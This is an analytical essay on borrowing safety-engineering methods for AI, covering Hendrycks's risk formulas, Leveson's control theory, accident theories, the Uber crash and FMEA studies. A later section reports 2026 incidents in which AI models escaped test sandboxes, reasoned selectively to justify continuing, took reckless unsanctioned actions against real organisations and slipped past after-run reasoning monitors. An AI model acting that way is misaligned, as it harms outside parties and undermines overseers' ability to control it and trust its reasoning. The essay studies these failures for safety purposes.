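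Soares had a narrow idea of safety engineering, limited to strong parts and good backups. An engineer trained by Leveson would begin with the losses, including a crew stranded in the wrong orbit. But his main point still holds, because a controller needs an adequate process model, and drawing a control structure won't supply one if nobody understands the physics.

Starting around 2020, some alignment researchers reviewed Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* on their forums. They liked the book and thought it useful for governing AI companies, but doubted that it would help anyone design an AI system. Leveson's method needs a hierarchy of controllers, but a neural network is a mass of learned numbers with no obvious levels to put constraints on. One reviewer saw alignment as supplying one constraint, that the AI tries to do what its operator wants, that society could build the others on.

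### Hendrycks and the systems view

Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, did much to bring the two fields together. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided research on safe machine learning into four areas:

- **Robustness:** models should withstand attacks and very unusual events.
- **Monitoring:** people should be able to detect misuse, hidden functions and unexpected abilities.
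- **Alignment:** models should pursue human values that are hard to write down, and pursue them safely.
- **Systemic safety:** the surroundings in which people use the models should be less dangerous.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for new research partly on the grounds that methods developed for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, so methods developed for software will probably not carry over to machine learning. Leveson had made a similar argument about software. They also want safety work to start early, citing a 1984 report on military aircraft which estimated that about 75 per cent of the decisions most critical to safety come early in development. They distinguish reliability from safety using the example of nuclear weapons, which are dependable machines but were made extremely unsafe by misunderstanding and political turmoil during the Cold War.

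Their idea of systemic safety is narrower than this example suggests. They propose using machine learning to defend computers against attack and to help political leaders forecast events. They thus treat the wider system as another place to apply machine learning, although they say that policy work is also essential and that they chose these problems for technical readers. They also expect that high-reliability organisations may one day run powerful models, and want detectors that warn operators without raising so many false alarms that the operators start to ignore them. They do not mention Leveson's doubts about the research on such organisations.

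In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside went further in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts addressed mainly to people already worried about existential risk. They offered it as a complement to existing approaches and based it on three "pillars": learn from how machine-learning research makes progress, avoid making AI more capable in the name of safety, and take a "sociotechnical systems view". The third post, *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, treats the research field as a system whose culture and incentives affect how safe future AI will be.

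A reader of that post objected that engineers improve systems by trial and error, but a misaligned AI might kill everyone at the first error. The reader also thought that systems theory puts better entities in control of worse ones, so it might put a superhuman AI in control of people.

The second objection misunderstands control, because the theory doesn't rank controllers by ability. An aviation regulator needs the authority to ground an aircraft and enough information to know when to do so, but it doesn't have to fly better than a pilot. A very capable AI threatens both the authority and the information, because it might resist being stopped or hide what it is doing, and that is a good reason to worry about the control structure. The first objection is more serious. Engineers also learn from near misses, but AI researchers can do the same only if smaller failures in dangerous systems provide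 some warning first.

### The risk formula

The fullest account of the borrowing is a paper from the same year. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, complain that research on existential risk from AI relies on "inchoate hazard analysis", and they offer a vocabulary from older industries. Its centre is a formula for the risk from a particular hazard:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

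*Hazard* here means how severe and how common the source of danger is. *Exposure* is how much people, property or systems come into contact with it, and *vulnerability* is how easily it damages them. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the three factors with everyday risks and match each factor to an area of AI safety research.

| Factor to reduce | Leak at a chemical plant | Car crash | AI research area |
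|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Use less dangerous chemicals | Drive more slowly | Alignment |
| Exposure | Build far from towns | Choose safer roads | Monitoring |
| Vulnerability | Give workers protective clothing | Wear a seatbelt | Robustness |

Systemic safety can reduce all three. An earlier version of the formula, in a footnote to the 2021 paper, uses a wet floor as its example. A fan dries the floor faster (systemic safety), a sign keeps people off it (monitoring), and young adults suffer less from a fall than elderly people do (robustness).

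Hendrycks and Mazeika say that the multiplication sign in the formula "merely indicates interaction". Halving one factor would therefore not necessarily halve the risk, and the factor that is easiest to halve is not necessarily the best one to work on. The formula works well as a checklist of places to intervene, because someone who thinks only about making models less deceptive may forget that a company can also limit what a deceptive model can reach.

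The factors match research areas less neatly. In the chemical plant, the workers are vulnerable and the chemicals are the hazard. In the AI column, alignment treats the model as the hazard, while robustness treats it as the thing an attacker might damage. Monitoring fits its factor only if somebody acts on what the monitor detects. Uber's managers could review their test drivers' behaviour but rarely did, so the ability to monitor did not protect anyone. Leveson's control structure shows this gap because it pairs every feedback channel with a controller who must act on it, whereas the formula does not include a controller.

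Hendrycks and Mazeika then extend the formula to allow for recovery:

$$\text{Risk} = \frac{\text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}}{\text{Ability to cope}}$$

If people lose control of a very powerful AI, their ability to cope may be zero. An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that its risk is "limitlessly great".

This conveys why permanent harms deserve special attention, but the mathematics fails for those same harms. Suppose one route to extinction is ten times as likely as another. Division by zero makes both risks infinite (or, strictly, undefined), so a researcher can't use the formula to choose which to work on, and halving the probability of either appears to achieve nothing. A simple repair is to let $p$ be the probability of an accident, $r$ the chance of recovering from it and $L$ the size of the loss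 without recovery, so that the expected loss is $p(1-r)L$. When recovery is impossible, $r=0$ and the expected loss is $pL$. That may be enormous, but as long as $L$ is finite, it falls when $p$ falls, and the likelier route has the greater expected loss.

### Nines of reliability

To measure how close a system comes to never failing, Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a unit that the mathematician Terence Tao had proposed in 2021. If an event succeeds with probability $p$, it has

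$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines of reliability. A success rate of 90 per cent is one nine, 99 per cent is two and 99.99 per cent is four. Each extra nine divides the failure rate by ten. Percentages hide this, since the step from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent looks trivial.

The unit is most useful for systems that do the same thing very often. Suppose an AI model completes each task with four nines of reliability, so that it fails once in 10,000 tasks on average. If people give it ten million tasks, the expected number of failures is

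$$10^7 \times 10^{-4} = 1{,}000.$$

More generally, $n$ tasks at $k$ nines produce $n \times 10^{-k}$ failures on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of having none at all is about $e^{-n \times 10^{-k}}$. For ten million tasks this gives:

| Nines per task | Expected failures | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 7 | 1 | 37% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 90% |
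| 9 | 0.01 | 99% |

How reliable a system needs to be depends on how much harm a failure could do. A thousand failures may be tolerable if each one is a badly worded email, but even 99.99999% reliability ("seven nines") is too low if a single failure could be catastrophic.

Copies of a model are unlikely to fail independently, because they all have the same weaknesses. An input that defeats one copy will probably defeat them all, and an attacker who finds it will use it repeatedly. The average number of failures might stay the same, but many could happen at once, which could be much worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that adversaries and unforeseen events make perfect reliability unattainable.

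They also use nines to argue that work on existential risk keeps its value even when the risk is already small. The argument assumes that an existential catastrophe strikes at random with a constant probability each year. If civilisation has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each year, it lasts 100 years on average, and if the chance is 99.9 per cent, it lasts 1,000 years. Each extra nine multiplies the expected lifetime by ten, so the returns on this work do not diminish steeply.

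The calculation is correct, and Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that it is simplistic, but it assumes that AI is the only thing that can end civilisation. If there are other risks, reducing the AI risk brings diminishing returns once one of them is larger. For example, if an engineered pandemic adds a separate yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, cutting the AI risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the expected lifetime from about 67 years to 167. Cutting it again to 0.01 per cent raises the expected lifetime only to 196 years, and no further cut can take it past 200.

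### Hazards, constraints and harms that can happen only once

Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard as "a source of danger with the potential to harm" and cite Leveson's book and a guide to emergency management. Leveson defines a hazard more narrowly, as a system state that leads to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. The broader definition suits emergency planners, who use a similar one. They cannot prevent an earthquake, so they move people away from the fault line and strengthen buildings. A chemical company or an AI developer creates its own dangers, and its engineers can use Leveson's definition to focus on the system, which is the part they can control.

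The difference shows in the paper's list of eight "speculative hazards and failure modes":

- weaponisation;
- enfeeblement, in which people hand over so much to machines that they can no longer govern themselves;
- eroded epistemics, in which misinformation and persuasive AI make people less rational;
- proxy misspecification, in which an AI pursues a faulty measure of what people want;
- value lock-in, in which one group's values become permanent;
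- emergent functionality, meaning abilities that nobody expected;
- deception;
- power-seeking behaviour.

In Leveson's terms, the eight items that Hendrycks and Mazeika list are of several different kinds. Value lock-in and enfeeblement are losses, deception corrupts the feedback that a controller depends on, and weaponisation is something people do. None of them is yet a state that an engineer could forbid. "An AI agent holds permissions that its operators cannot revoke" is such a state, and inverting it gives a constraint that somebody can check. The broader definition makes it easier to gather everyone's worries in one list, but an analyst still has to identify such states and constraints before using the list to guide a design. Hendrycks and Mazeika could have kept Leveson's definition and called the items "threats" or "concerns" without losing anything they needed.

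Hendrycks and Mazeika's return to reliability and probability is easier to defend. In their argument about civilisation's lifetime, "success" means that no catastrophe happens, so its probability is a probability of safety, whatever they call it. Leveson's objection to using reliability as a measure of safety therefore doesn't count against that argument. It does fully apply to the ten million tasks above, since the controller at the English chemical reactor would have scored very well on tasks completed as specified.

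Her other worry, that nobody can know the probability, is much more serious for harms that can happen only once. Engineers can estimate a failure rate for ordinary tasks by counting failures. To be 95 per cent confident that a system has at least $k$ nines, they need about $3 \times 10^k$ consecutive trials without a failure, which for seven nines is 30 million. The trials also have to resemble real use, and models that recognise tests may behave differently in them. For human extinction there are no trials to count, so researchers can't measure whether a given piece of work has added another nine, even if they can say that one would be valuable.

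Hendrycks and Mazeika write that existential risks "cannot be tolerated even once". This seems to support Leveson's safety constraints, which must always hold, more than a scale on which failures become gradually rarer. But stating a constraint doesn't guarantee that it will hold, and people who divide money and effort among several dangers have to judge which is likelier. It is therefore reasonable to use probability to set priorities, but it would be a mistake to let it replace constraints in system design, because a designer who aims for "more nines" of reliability has no particular state to rule out.

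Hendrycks and Mazeika adapt a diagram of a control structure from Leveson's book and agree with her that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the way the parts of a system interact. They also recommend several design principles, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and making sure that no agent can misuse the system alone. These principles translate easily into constraints. But Hendrycks and Mazeika use the control structure to illustrate how many things influence safety, and don't work through it to find unsafe control actions, as an analyst would in STPA.

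### Can indirect causes justify anything?

The control structure supports the paper's most consequential argument, which is about what counts as safety research. People who fund work on existential risk often ask how a project would directly prevent a catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that this question assumes a simple chain from cause to effect. Accidents in complex systems have many contributing causes, some of them remote, so research can reduce risk without fixing any particular failure. They list the systemic factors that such research might improve:

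- safety culture, which they call crucial, quoting Leveson's view that it is the most important thing to fix;
- the cost of adding safety features;
- monitoring tools, inspection and preventive maintenance;
- the staff, computing power and data available to safety teams;
- whether a field rewards people for improving safety;
- the awareness and judgement of leaders;
- pressure to produce quickly or beat competitors;
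- social pressure, rules and regulations.

The argument allows some work that a requirement for direct effects would wrongly exclude. For example, making a safeguard much cheaper without making it more effective removes no failure mode, but companies that skipped it because of its price may then use it. Building a good test for a neglected problem can also help indirectly if it draws other researchers to that problem.

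Accidents have indirect causes, but it doesn't follow that a particular project improves one of them. Almost any AI research can be linked to something on the list through enough steps. For example, a faster chip makes safety tests cheaper, and a more accurate chatbot might improve a leader's judgement.

To guard against this, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety, and to show that it improves the balance between the two. For example, more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so building a more accurate classifier does not improve safety beyond what would have happened anyway, whereas improving anomaly detection at the same accuracy does. This test excludes the chip and the chatbot. But it requires a safety metric, and the examples they give, such as accuracy under attack, are measurements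 of a model. They offer no metric for safety culture or the judgement of leaders, where claims of an indirect benefit are hardest to check.

By itself, the argument from indirect causes supports MIRI's abstract research as much as it supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's programme. In 2015 MIRI defended research on logical uncertainty, the study of how to reason when one hasn't worked out all the consequences of what one knows. Soares conceded that mishandling it would not cause any specific AI disaster. He too argued from indirect effects: he thought later work on alignment would depend on this research, much as plotting a course to the Moon depends on calculus. Hendrycks and Mazeika are sceptical of such abstract research because it gets little correction from experiments and does not improve safety culture among the people who will build advanced AI. These may be good criticisms, but they are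 separate from the argument about indirect causes.

The textbook that followed, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), covers safety engineering and complex systems, and warns that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. If so, a project with a long and indirect route to its benefit needs more evidence than one with a short route, because more can go wrong along the way. It would be reasonable to require a researcher to name the factor, explain how the project would change it, and say what observation would show that it had not. For the cheaper safeguard, that observation would be that companies still don't use it.

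### The X-Risk Sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned their analysis into the X-Risk Sheet, a fifteen-item form that researchers can attach to a paper. Researchers explain how the work reduces existential risk, list its direct and "diffuse" effects, and describe a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They also explain how it improves safety more than capabilities and name a way it might do harm. Several tick-boxes cover possible weaknesses, such as fragile results or competitive pressure that would discourage companies from using the method.

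One box on the sheet differs sharply from Leveson's view. Researchers tick it if their approach depends strongly on handcrafted features, expert supervision or human reliability, and the explanation quotes a "law" that any system depending on human reliability is unreliable. Leveson, however, relies on well-equipped people to rescue some situations. The sheet has no item about who will operate the finished system or who could stop it.

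Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers, two of which they had helped to write:

- *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* trains models on deliberately misleading inputs.
- *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, one of their own, marks the morality of actions in 25 text adventure games.
- *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, also their own, trains detectors on varied examples of unusual data.
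- *Neural Cleanse* finds and removes hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.
- *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves that, under certain assumptions, the best strategy for many goals involves gaining power.

Some of the answers are frank. According to the sheet for the adventure games, the team sped up a widely used software library, which helps capabilities research. The sheet for *Neural Cleanse* notes that armies might trust AI more if they could reliably remove hidden triggers. For the paper on power-seeking, however, the answer to the question about possible harm is "N/A".

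The answers about diffuse effects support the worry that indirect causes can justify too much. Four of the five sheets claim a benefit to safety culture. The reason given for the training method is that the paper created a metric, and for *Neural Cleanse* that it introduced new ideas, but most successful papers do one or the other. Safety culture in Leveson's sense concerns how an organisation behaves when safety conflicts with a deadline, and none of the sheets gives evidence that this behaviour changed.

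All five papers also predate the form. The examples therefore show that finished research can be described in these terms, but not whether a sheet would lead anyone to choose a different project. The form has no score or threshold, and its instructions say that no single answer settles whether the work is relevant. A later paper on reading and controlling concepts inside language models, *Representation Engineering* (2023), includes a completed sheet in its appendix. Hendrycks and Mazeika were among its authors.

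## What counts as the cause of an accident

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that accidents have many causes, some of them remote. Investigators still have to decide which causes to put first, and that decision largely determines what changes afterwards. A company that blames a crash on a careless driver will look for a better one, but a better driver won't help much if the company caused the crash by leaving one person to watch a machine for hours. Safety researchers had several competing ideas about what counts as the cause long before AI researchers borrowed them, and AI researchers often conflate them.

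### Five ideas that are easy to confuse

In the *chain-of-events model*, which Leveson designed STAMP to replace, investigators trace the damage back until they reach an event they are willing to call the root cause. The model has no rule for where to stop, and investigators often stop at the person closest to the accident, whose mistake is usually the easiest to see.

Perrow's system accidents are better known as *normal accidents*, from the title of a 1984 book that he wrote partly in response to the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that an accident is inevitable in a system whose parts interact in ways that operators can't follow and where each event sets off the next too quickly for anyone to step in (tight coupling). Reorganising doesn't help, because unexpected interactions require people on the spot who can decide for themselves, tight coupling requires strict central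 control, and no organisation can have both. Heather Williams and Roman Yampolskiy apply the theory to AI in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021). They expect more normal accidents as AI components take on broader roles and make systems harder to understand.

Rasmussen's *drift towards higher risk* can happen in much simpler systems. Managers look for savings and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Each adjustment makes sense to the person making it, but together they move the organisation towards the limit of safe operation, and often nobody knows where that limit is until they cross it.

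The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals, so engineers and managers gradually came to regard the damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this *normalisation of deviance*. Her account adds to Rasmussen's explanation of why practice moves towards danger by showing why the people involved may not notice.

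*Just culture*, a term associated with the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, concerns how organizations respond after something goes wrong. People won't report mistakes if they expect punishment, so a just culture protects those who make honest mistakes, but not those who are reckless or cause harm deliberately. Dekker thinks people argue too much about which acts to protect and too little about who gets to decide. Just culture is one part of safety culture, and it doesn't explain why accidents happen.

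If Perrow is right, good management can only postpone some accidents, whereas the organisations that Rasmussen and Vaughan describe could have acted in time to prevent theirs. But Andrew Critch and David Krueger point out in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that Perrow blamed some disasters on serious managerial failures and did not think them inevitable.

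### The Uber crash in Tempe

Each idea highlights a different aspect of the 2018 Uber crash that Raji and Dobbe discussed. The crash killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

| Idea | What an investigator looks for | What it picks out at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of events | The last mistake before the harm | The test driver was looking at a phone |
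| Normal accident | Interactions too obscure or too fast to correct | The software kept reclassifying the woman and lost her path each time. It then held off braking for a second, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking |
| Drift | Pressures that wear away a safety margin | Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one |
| Normalisation of deviance | Warning signs that people have come to accept | Little evidence, because managers rarely checked what drivers were doing |
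| Just culture | Who decides who is to blame | Arizona prosecutors, who charged only the driver |

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2020 they charged the driver with negligent homicide, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes the driver as a "moral crumple zone", a phrase from the researcher Madeleine Elish, because the driver absorbed the blame for a whole system as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The paper adds that people make poor backups for automation because their attention fades when they only have to watch. By relying on one person in that role, Uber made the driver's lapse in attention likely.

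The NTSB made many of the same criticisms of Uber, so the company's part in the accident was clear from the investigation. It was obscured in the criminal case, where the driver was the only defendant. Kroll and colleagues also say that analysts should generally assume operators act in good faith. That is a sensible starting point, though it is harder to defend when a driver looks at a phone throughout the trip.

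### Six lessons from disasters

The title *Unsafe at any AUC* adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on carmakers who blamed crashes on drivers. AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model sorts one kind of thing from another. Kroll and colleagues argue that a system that causes harm is unsafe whatever its score. They list six lessons that they think AI companies have yet to learn:

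- **Organisations underestimate risk.** The developers of one American healthcare model worried about bias, but used past spending to measure how ill patients were. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.
- **Incentives push safety aside.** Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX had already worked on a military tanker, although the two versions differed in ways that pilots didn't know about.
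- **Permanent rush uses up safety margins.** At Chernobyl, managers delayed a safety test late into the night so that nearby factories could meet their quotas.
- **Staff hide bad news.** When a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later.
- **Safe components don't make a safe system.** This is Leveson's point about reliability.
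- **Designers push responsibility down to operators and users**, as Uber did.

Kroll and colleagues chose all these cases because they ended badly. Plenty of technology companies rush, chase growth and dislike bad news without having a disaster, and the paper doesn't compare them with the companies that had one. The lessons are useful as a list of things to check, but a company can't use them to judge how much danger it is in.

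Kroll and colleagues mainly criticize AI safety research for looking for better components. They say researchers make models more reliable, set stricter requirements for them, or add audits and documents that nobody has shown to reduce risk. They count alignment as a stricter requirement, which is fair, since an aligned model is still one component. The criticism applies to much of the field, including the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," but it describes Hendrycks's work poorly. Kroll and colleagues name him among those who think traditional ideas of safety won't work for AI, although his own list of systemic factors begins with safety culture.

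They are more original on culture. They warn that engineers tend to treat it like an operating system that a company can install. Appointing an official critic achieves little if colleagues regard the criticism as a formality, or if the critic lacks independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions.

The best example Kroll and colleagues give of a working arrangement is the "error budget" that Google uses for its online services. Managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, and they postpone new launches once it has used that up. They can override this rule, but they have to explain why afterwards. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that reliable services are also good business for Google. They expect that where safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests, only outside pressure such as regulation will make the company keep its commitment.

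### Does accident theory exclude existential risk?

Kroll and colleagues "reject questions of risk 'from AI,' as a disaster in itself", along with questions about hypothetical future inventions. They say people who worry about such risks ignore safety science and consider only technical fixes. They also think these worries distract from how harm arises in particular, real systems.

The accusation of ignoring safety science is wrong as a general claim. Critch and Krueger's 2020 agenda for preventing human extinction uses Perrow's theory and the research on high-reliability organisations. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, has a chapter on organisational risks and cites Perrow, Leveson's book and nuclear regulators' documents on safety culture. Applying such theories is harder than citing them, though, and Critch and Krueger suggest only that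 someone might one day turn them into quantitative principles for delegating tasks to powerful AI systems.

The worry about distraction has more merit, because the question "Will AI kill everyone?" specifies no system boundary, controllers or feedback for an analyst to examine. But this is a reason to ask a more specific question, such as who could stop a given company's agents if they began copying themselves. Engineers routinely analyse systems that don't exist yet, because changing a design is cheapest before it is built. Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. They also list limited imagination among the reasons organisations underestimate risk.

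Kroll and colleagues conclude that accidents must be "survivable transitions of entire systems". Human extinction would be the clearest violation of that standard, so anyone who accepts it has a reason to ask which accidents people would not survive. Kroll and colleagues may still be right that present harms deserve more attention, but that depends on how likely and how large the harms are, which a theory of how accidents happen can't establish.

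### When AI models left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth.

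In all four cases, the task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The model was told it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests.

Outsiders disagreed about what kind of incidents these were. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story". The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described the Anthropic cases similarly. The US Senate, by contrast, held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", at which Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, testified.

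In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). By September it had changed its diagnosis. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* named the misconfiguration and also two kinds of misaligned behaviour. These were biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

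The July diagnosis had relied on the models' written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as simulated. Researchers then reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the most serious case, with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed individual outputs from the incident to separate copies of the model without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

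This shows a limit to what AI safety research can borrow from accident investigation. Accident investigators assume good faith partly so that people will keep telling them the truth. The "blameless postmortem culture" that Anthropic invoked in July suits the staff of two companies. But investigators don't need to assume good faith from a model, because they can rerun it and test whether its stated reasons explain its actions.

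The two readings lead to different repairs, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes work on both.

| | Reading centred on the model | Reading centred on the system |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Claude read evidence selectively and accepted the risk of harm | Nobody verified that the tests were sealed, and nobody stopped the runs |
| Who has to act | Training and alignment teams | Managers, security staff and outside testers |
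| What changes | Repair training tasks that reward cheating, add alignment training, and test for biased reasoning | Verify isolation before every test, confirm that the task is solvable, state limits as instructions, and monitor runs live |
| What remains | Other unsealed tests, and any misbehaviour that survives training | The same model wherever it has internet access for good reason |

Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Retraining is a less certain safeguard. In a simulated version of one case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30 per cent of the time.

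But a misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as it usually did at the time, so there was no faulty setting to repair. An analyst could still criticise that practice, which the institute has since changed, but somebody will always have a good reason to connect a model to the internet.

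A system-centred analysis should also look beyond the open connection to Anthropic's monitoring. The earliest incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found none of the incidents until July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. It had the transcripts all along but generally reviewed only a sample, much as Uber had rarely checked on its test drivers.

The models' behaviour also has an organisational history. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings that tasks were flawed. This looks like the drift Rasmussen described. But the company also resisted drift when it froze changes to those tasks for about a month in April and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of them.

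In a separate experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks, and the model then tended to break out of simulated test environments. This makes a link between hurried training and the incidents plausible but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, and that reasoning did not become more common during training.

Perrow's theory fits the incidents poorly, since a simple check would have found the open connection. It is more useful for thinking about remedies, because every added safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's reasoning led the monitors, like the model, to treat the environment as simulated. A second safeguard adds little if the same false statement defeats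 both. Anthropic's new live monitors did catch the behaviour reliably, so the problem was the design of the after-run monitors, not monitoring in general. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson in arguing that extra controls help when designers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system.

In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company then suspended live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Leveson would probably approve, since removing a hazard is safer than trusting a component to avoid it. But the suspension does not cover the cases that arose in internal use. It may also make tests less realistic, and a developer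 that never observes a model on the live internet learns less about how it will behave there.

### Who draws the line

Outside investigators depend on what a company's staff will tell them, so just culture matters here too. Suppose an AI company dismisses a safety researcher for giving an outside evaluator confidential information about a model. If the researcher deliberately broke a reasonable rule, a just culture allows the dismissal. Dekker would also ask who decided that the researcher had done so. If the company wrote the rule, investigated the breach and chose the penalty, it was judging a case while having its own interest in what the evaluator learned about it. Even if the company acted fairly, other employees would have little reason to trust its decision and might keep quiet.

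Aviation and medicine have protected reporting schemes partly for this reason. Anthropic's agreement with METR over the test incidents is a small example of a similar rule in AI. It expressly permits employees to share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement covers one investigation and initially runs for eight weeks.

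## Hazard analysis for social and ethical harms

Hazard analysts look for the causes of harm before it happens, rather than afterwards as accident investigators do. Since 2022, Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University and several colleagues have studied whether hazard analysis works for AI products whose worst effects are social. Examples could be a chatbot that gives worse answers to people from poor districts, or an image generator that draws only Western subjects well. They tried FMEA, which engineers have used since the 1940s, and Leveson's STPA.

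### Scoring failures with FMEA

An analyst who uses FMEA goes through a product part by part, or through a process step by step:

1. List what each part or step has to do.
2. List the ways in which it could go wrong, called failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its *severity* from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score its likelihood, called *occurrence*, from 1 to 10.
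5. Identify the check that would reveal the failure and score *detection* from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deal with the highest numbers first.

The detection scale is easy to misread. A score of 10 means the failure is very hard to detect, so hidden failures rank higher.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied the method to text-to-image models, which draw a picture from a written description (a prompt). Before training such a model, engineers filter out records that contain sensitive personal data. Suppose nobody has told them to, so all the sensitive data stays in. The analysts gave this failure the maximum severity of 10, because the model might reproduce the data. They scored occurrence at 4, and detection at 2 because the development team checks the data before training starts. The risk priority number is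 therefore

$$10 \times 4 \times 2 = 80.$$

They scored two other failures of the same filter:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misses some sensitive data | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| Filter also removes harmless data, leaving too little for training | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |
| Nobody filters the data | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |

The partial failure reasonably ranks first, since it is more likely than a missing filter and harder to notice. But a shortage of training data ranks above a missing filter, which would leave every private record in, so a team with time for two repairs would skip the most severe of the three failures. The scores are only ranks, and nobody has shown that a severity of 10 is twice as bad as a severity of 5, so multiplying them gives a number that looks more like a measurement than it is.

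### What practitioners thought

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies about the methods before trying them. The interviews, reported in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), took place between June and August 2022. All 30 practitioners managed or studied the social and ethical risks of machine learning, but only two were engineers.

The interviewees had no shared definition of the risks they managed. Some meant harm to users or to marginalised groups, some meant breaches of their company's published AI principles, and fewer meant violations of human rights. They usually began by brainstorming possible harms and reading about similar products. Engineers also ran tests, for instance to compare a model's accuracy across groups of people, and managers questioned product teams about how they had worked. Four of the six companies had a formal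 ethics review, but interviewees said only some teams use it where it is optional.

The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed each for ten minutes. The interviewees agreed that both would bring some order to their work. FMEA resembled exercises that some already did, but they doubted that anyone could list the separate functions of a large model. The method also does not prompt an analyst to ask who will use the product and where. They liked that STPA starts from bad outcomes and puts people in the same diagram as software. One ethicist warned that any such diagram replaces social relations with crude proxies. Others asked how either method could work for a model with no fixed use, a concern similar to Dobbe's objection to general-purpose AI.

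Ten minutes is enough to learn whether a method appeals to people, but not whether they could use it. The interviewees seem to have known this, since they wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before exploring it. The paper describes FMEA's detection scale backwards, which would give the highest priority to the failures that are easiest to catch.

The obstacles they described came mostly from how companies work, not from either method. Product teams get credit for launching products and researchers for publishing papers, so both see risk assessment as a delay. The people who assess a product often cannot order changes to it. One researcher said it was very difficult to get anyone to write down a model of the whole system, which is what STPA's second step requires. A product manager thought companies would "need to hire an entirely new type of person".

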